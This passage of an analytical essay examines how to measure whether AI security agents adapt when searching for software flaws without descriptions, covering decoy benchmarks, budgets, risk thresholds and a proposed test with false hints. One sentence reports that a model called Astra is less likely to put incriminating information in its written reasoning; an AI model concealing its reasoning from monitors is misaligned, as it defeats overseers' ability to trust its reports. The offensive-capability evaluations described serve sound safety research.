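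A grader can also misidentify the flaw an agent used. OpenAI found that SEC-bench Pro's public grader could not trace the causes of crashes accurately enough, which limited the score even a perfect agent could achieve. OpenAI added an agent that reads the transcript and checks whether repairing the relevant source files stops the attack.

The style of a model's reports can affect its discovery score. On OpenAI's internal test of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes this was because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. If so, the difference in scores is weak evidence of how well either model searches for flaws.

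### What else makes searching hard

The argument also depends on the assumption that searching for a flaw is mainly a matter of probing and revising. But an agent usually has more ideas than it can test. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* that checking a possible flaw takes an agent much more work than thinking of one. If the failed checks reveal little about its remaining ideas, as on the website with 120 hypotheses, the agent may run out of time however well it reasons.

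The same researchers built RedHerring, which adds decoys to a program's source code. A decoy resembles a known kind of flaw, but an attacker can never reach the dangerous part. Agents used between 31% and 52% of their output tokens checking decoys. An agent warned that there might be decoys changed its search strategy, but it still found 37% fewer real flaws than an agent given the same warning and no decoys. The agent had adapted, but false leads still used up its budget, so a low score doesn't prove weak adaptation.

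Budgets also differ widely between studies. In 2024, GPT-4 averaged 21 actions per attempt when it wasn't given descriptions of the vulnerabilities. In OpenAI's tests on a current browser, Astra worked for 29 hours before its first success and could use up to 64 helper agents. A model that fails after 21 actions might have succeeded if it had 29 hours.

Poor tools can make the search even harder. Fang and colleagues report that several web pages exceeded the size limit for a tool's response, so GPT-4 couldn't read them in full and had to pick out buttons and forms by their labels in the page's code. An agent that knows which form it wants can manage this way, but it is much harder for one looking for anything suspicious. Other pages had no links leading to them, so the agent teams never found them.

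Some flaws also leave few visible signs. A shop's vulnerability to the ACIDRain attack depends on how its server handles database transactions, which a visitor can't see. A failed test might mean that the shop is safe or that the agent got the timing wrong.

A defender of the argument could reply that dealing with such obstacles is part of adaptation. A resourceful agent would guess the addresses of hidden pages, write a program to search oversized ones and save part of its budget for new ideas. This reply is fair if the agent could have noticed the obstacle and had the means to overcome it, but not if it received no sign that anything was missing or ran out of time during a sensible search.

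Some failures are clearly failures to revise a wrong assumption. In *Optional Traps* (2026), a small model running on a local computer found the secret key it needed to download some records, then tried one wrong address after another until its three minutes were up. The search was mostly over and the model had the right tools, but it didn't question its idea of where the records were. This was a single run, so it is only an illustration. Nobody has measured what share of the description gap comes from failures like this one.

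### Three ways to narrow the gap

Even if the extra work were mostly revision, a change in the gap could have several causes. For example, an agent might attack websites that each have 20 pages, one of which contains a flaw. With descriptions of the flaws, it exploits 80% of them. Without descriptions, it has time to test only five pages per site, so it finds 25% of the flaws and exploits 80% of those, for an overall success rate of 20%.

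| Invented case | With description | Without description | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 25% × 80% = 20% | 60 points |
| The agent learns more from each failed test | 80% | 75% × 80% = 60% | 20 points |
| A faster browser lets it test 15 pages | 80% | 75% × 80% = 60% | 20 points |
| Vaguer descriptions lead it to the right page only half the time | 50% × 80% = 40% | 20% | 20 points |

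The gap shrinks by 40 points in all three cases, but the agent adapts better in only one of them. The faster browser produces the same success rates as better adaptation, so those rates alone cannot distinguish the two. An experimenter would have to hold the number of tests constant or read the transcripts to tell them apart.

The gap can also shrink because exploitation gets harder. If a new defence halved the agent's chance of exploiting any flaw it knew about, its success rates would fall to 40% and 10%, and the gap would fall from 60 points to 30. The ratio of the two rates would stay at 25%, as it should, because the agent would be no better at searching.

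The gap can widen even as adaptation improves. Suppose a new model exploits 80% of the flaws it knows about, up from 40%, and finds 40% of flaws on its own, up from 25%. Its success rate without descriptions rises from 10% to 32%, but the gap grows from 30 to 48 percentage points.

Real models can improve unevenly in this way. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, scored 48% on ExploitGym's known flaws, compared with Astra's 42%. On FrontierCyber, which gives agents real systems and no description of any flaw, it solved 90 of 288 challenges and Astra solved 96, as Atom Heart Magazine reports. The difference on FrontierCyber is small enough to be due to chance, and the two benchmarks use different targets. Still, GPT-6 Cyber may only have become better at exploitation, but subtracting one score from the other would make it look worse than Astra at adapting.

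### Zero-days without adaptation

Neither a low nor a high score without vulnerability descriptions proves how well agents adapt. A high score may come from a broad search, which can find zero-days without any agent learning from a mistake.

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, and all but one of the flaws in them were zero-days when OpenAI published the results. Astra succeeded on ten of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Because the number of targets is fixed, these counts can be read as success rates. They show that Astra is much better at such attacks, but they don't show whether it revises its ideas more effectively or starts with better ones.

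OpenAI's browser test gives more direct evidence. Astra's first working attack was on a build that lacked some of the defences in the public release. When OpenAI's experts discovered this, they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The extra defences presumably blocked part of the original attack, so Astra probably had to change its method. However, the experts, not Astra, noticed that the build was wrong, and OpenAI has withheld the details that would show how Astra changed the attack.

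*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, describes another promising case. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a way for an app to alter text messages that it had permission only to read. Astra studied the phone's software, tested its ideas on databases of its own, and touched the target message only after confirming that the attack worked. Testing ideas where mistakes do no harm is a good way to learn from failure, but Irregular doesn't describe any idea that Astra had to abandon.

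### Projects with slower feedback

The last step of the argument extends the result to other kinds of work. Software gives an agent unusually good feedback. A page usually responds within seconds, and the agent can often repeat a test under the same conditions. If an attack breaks the target, the experimenter can restore it from a copy.

By comparison, a plant breeder testing a new variety of wheat may get one result a year, and a poor harvest could be due to the variety, the soil or the weather. Suppose the breeder thinks the new variety has an even chance of being better than the old one. A better variety produces a good harvest in 60% of years, and a worse one in 40%. One bad harvest lowers the breeder's confidence that the new variety is better only from 50% to 40%. It would take 12 bad harvests in a row to lower it to 1% or less. On the ticket site, a test that gives the right answer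 99% of the time can do this in a single run.

Dropping an idea after one clear failure is sensible on the ticket site, but it would lead an agent to reject good varieties of wheat. Practice with software could therefore teach an agent to revise its ideas too quickly in other fields.

The Astra system card allows a rough check on transfer, because OpenAI tested the same model on other kinds of work. Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity did not extend evenly to biology:

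| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein (1 is perfect) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting how well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble (1 is perfect) | 0.529 | 0.528 |

CyScenarioBench is the most relevant of the four, because Irregular designed it to test "planning, adaptation, and recovery from intermediate failures" in long attacks. Its tasks are still attacks on software, though. The two biology tests show that progress in hacking need not bring equal progress elsewhere. But they don't test error recovery, because they ask for predictions from data, which gives the model little chance to notice and correct a mistake.

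Another of OpenAI's biology tests comes closer to measuring adaptation. It follows a population of bacteria-infecting viruses for 30 days, and each day the model sees new data and predicts which mutations will appear next. Astra's error score was 13.13, well above OpenAI's threshold of 9.40, which is based partly on a simple statistical method. The model can update its predictions in this test, but it can't choose its own experiments.

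Questions about failed laboratory work gave mixed results. On one set, Astra had to find the error in an unpublished procedure from a description of what went wrong. It answered 48% correctly, above the 36% that marks the top fifth of human experts. On a similar set based on published procedures, it scored 41%, below the experts' mark of 54%. Astra's refusals lowered both scores. These questions test whether a model can explain a failure, which is part of recovering from one, but they don't require it to try out its explanation.

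Astra also solved about 78% of 41 debugging problems from OpenAI's own research, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. This is good evidence that it can diagnose problems in long technical projects, but weak evidence that this ability transfers to slower fields, because debugging is also work on software.

Newer models tend to improve at many things at once, so parallel gains in hacking and debugging would not show that both depend on the same skill. A better study would compare models that have similar general ability but differ in how well they revise their ideas in security tests. If the models that revised better also recovered from more errors in slow projects, that would support the argument's last step.

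### Why risk thresholds ask a different question

AI developers also distinguish between known and unknown flaws when judging how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of concern, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human guidance. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

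In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating in November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by mid-August. However, OpenAI's September documents still use the 2025 criteria.

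These criteria concern the harm a model could cause. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It bases the Critical level on the danger that a single attacker could break into military or industrial systems. A model that found zero-days by running thousands of copies in a blind search would be as dangerous as one that found them by learning from its mistakes, and would also meet the threshold.

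A model can also adapt well but still stay below the threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High because it could find flaws and build parts of exploits but couldn't complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. The model may have revised many ideas successfully before it got stuck.

How a model succeeds matters for predicting harm. If Astra could only recall old exploits, it would mainly threaten unpatched systems, so the new V8 flaws and the zero-days are better evidence for the Critical rating than the perfect score on ExploitBench. But the rating requires only that the ability extends to new flaws, whatever the reason.

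The evidence for the rating is open to debate, though it doesn't bear directly on whether Astra adapts well. OpenAI reports that Astra carried out complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and OpenAI's experts were not allowed to give it ideas. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. The difference may be partly because OpenAI's browser and operating system tests had access to the public internet, while Irregular's tests did not.

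The description gap also has a practical use for defenders. Help Net Security reports that after searching the Linux kernel, OpenAI predicted that even less capable models may be able to build exploits once flaws become public. An attacker with such a model gains a lot from a published description, so defenders need to install patches quickly.

### A more telling test

A better test of adaptation would give agents misleading information as well as missing information. It could use 40 privately written programs, so that no model could remember their flaws. Each agent would attack every program under six conditions:

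| Condition | What the agent receives | What the program contains | What an adaptive agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | Only the program | One flaw | Use failed tests to narrow the search |
| Partial hint | The class or location of the flaw | One flaw | Search only what the hint leaves open |
| True description | An accurate description | One flaw | Exploit it |
| False description | A description of the wrong class and page | One flaw elsewhere | Check the claim, drop it and search elsewhere |
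| Patched decoy | A description of a flaw that has since been fixed | A different flaw | Recognise that the fix works and move on |
| Nothing to find | The same description as for the patched decoy | No planted flaw | Report that it found nothing |

Every run would have the same tools and limits on actions, tokens and time. The experimenters would warn all agents that descriptions might be wrong, so that none gained an advantage by guessing that it was in a test. Five runs per program and condition would make 1,200 runs for each model. At the $4.39 per attempt that Zhu and colleagues paid in 2024, those runs would cost about $5,300. At the $100 it cost to have Mythos 5.1 adapt the PHP exploit, they would cost $120,000.

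The false descriptions would show how much time an agent wastes on a bad lead. Suppose it has 100 actions, succeeds 20% of the time without a description, and has a chance of success proportional to the number of actions it spends searching. If it needs ten actions to reject a false description, its success rate should fall to 18%. If it never rejects the description, the rate falls to zero. More generally:

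share of the budget wasted ≈ 1 − (success rate with false description / success rate with no description)

This works only if the programs are easy enough for the agent to succeed reasonably often without a description. The RedHerring results roughly fit the formula. The warned agent found 37% fewer flaws, and agents in that study used 31% to 52% of their output tokens on decoys.

The experimenters would also have reviewers score the transcripts without knowing which model produced them. The reviewers would mark each result that contradicted the agent's current idea and judge whether its next few actions made sense in light of that result. They would do the same for results that revealed nothing new, because some agents change direction often, whatever the results. If an agent changed course after 70% of contradictory results and 60% of uninformative ones, the evidence would account for only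 ten percentage points. An agent with rates of 50% and 5% would change course less often but respond far more to the evidence.

Reviewers should judge what a model does rather than the reasons it writes down. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A model's explanation for changing its approach may therefore leave out the real cause.

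Several studies have already tried parts of this design. The closest is *ATOBench* (2026), which keeps the task, flaw, tools and budget the same but alters some of the target's responses before the agent sees them. The agent must then judge whether the flaw is real from evidence that may be false. *ATOBench* distinguishes agents that keep probing after they have lost any sound basis for their conclusions from agents that recover the evidence but fail to use it in their reports, and warns that a busy agent isn't necessarily making progress.

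*AgentSnare* (2026) tested false claims that a defender might plant on a server. One was that the server ran an old program with a well-known flaw, but the agent found and recorded the real version. Another was that an account had a weak password. The agent checked the list of accounts, found that this one didn't exist, and gave up the idea. The agent responded correctly to the false description in both cases, but two cases can't show how common this is.

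*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) uses graded hints, varying whether a model receives a flaw's description, its catalogue number, security advisories and related files from GitHub.

| Part of the proposed test | Existing work |
|---|---|
| Same flaws with and without descriptions | *AgentXploit* |
| Graded information | *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* |
| Protection against leaked answers | *VEX-Bench* |
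| False claims about the target | *AgentSnare* |
| Decoys that use up a fixed budget | RedHerring, by Zhang and colleagues |
| Altered evidence with everything else held constant | *ATOBench* |

The placement of the decoys would matter too. In two runs of *Optional Traps*, the agent ignored every decoy and reached its goal in six web requests, because a real weakness was easy to reach. An agent that never touches a decoy gets no contrary evidence from it, so the decoy has to be on the path the agent would take if it followed the description.
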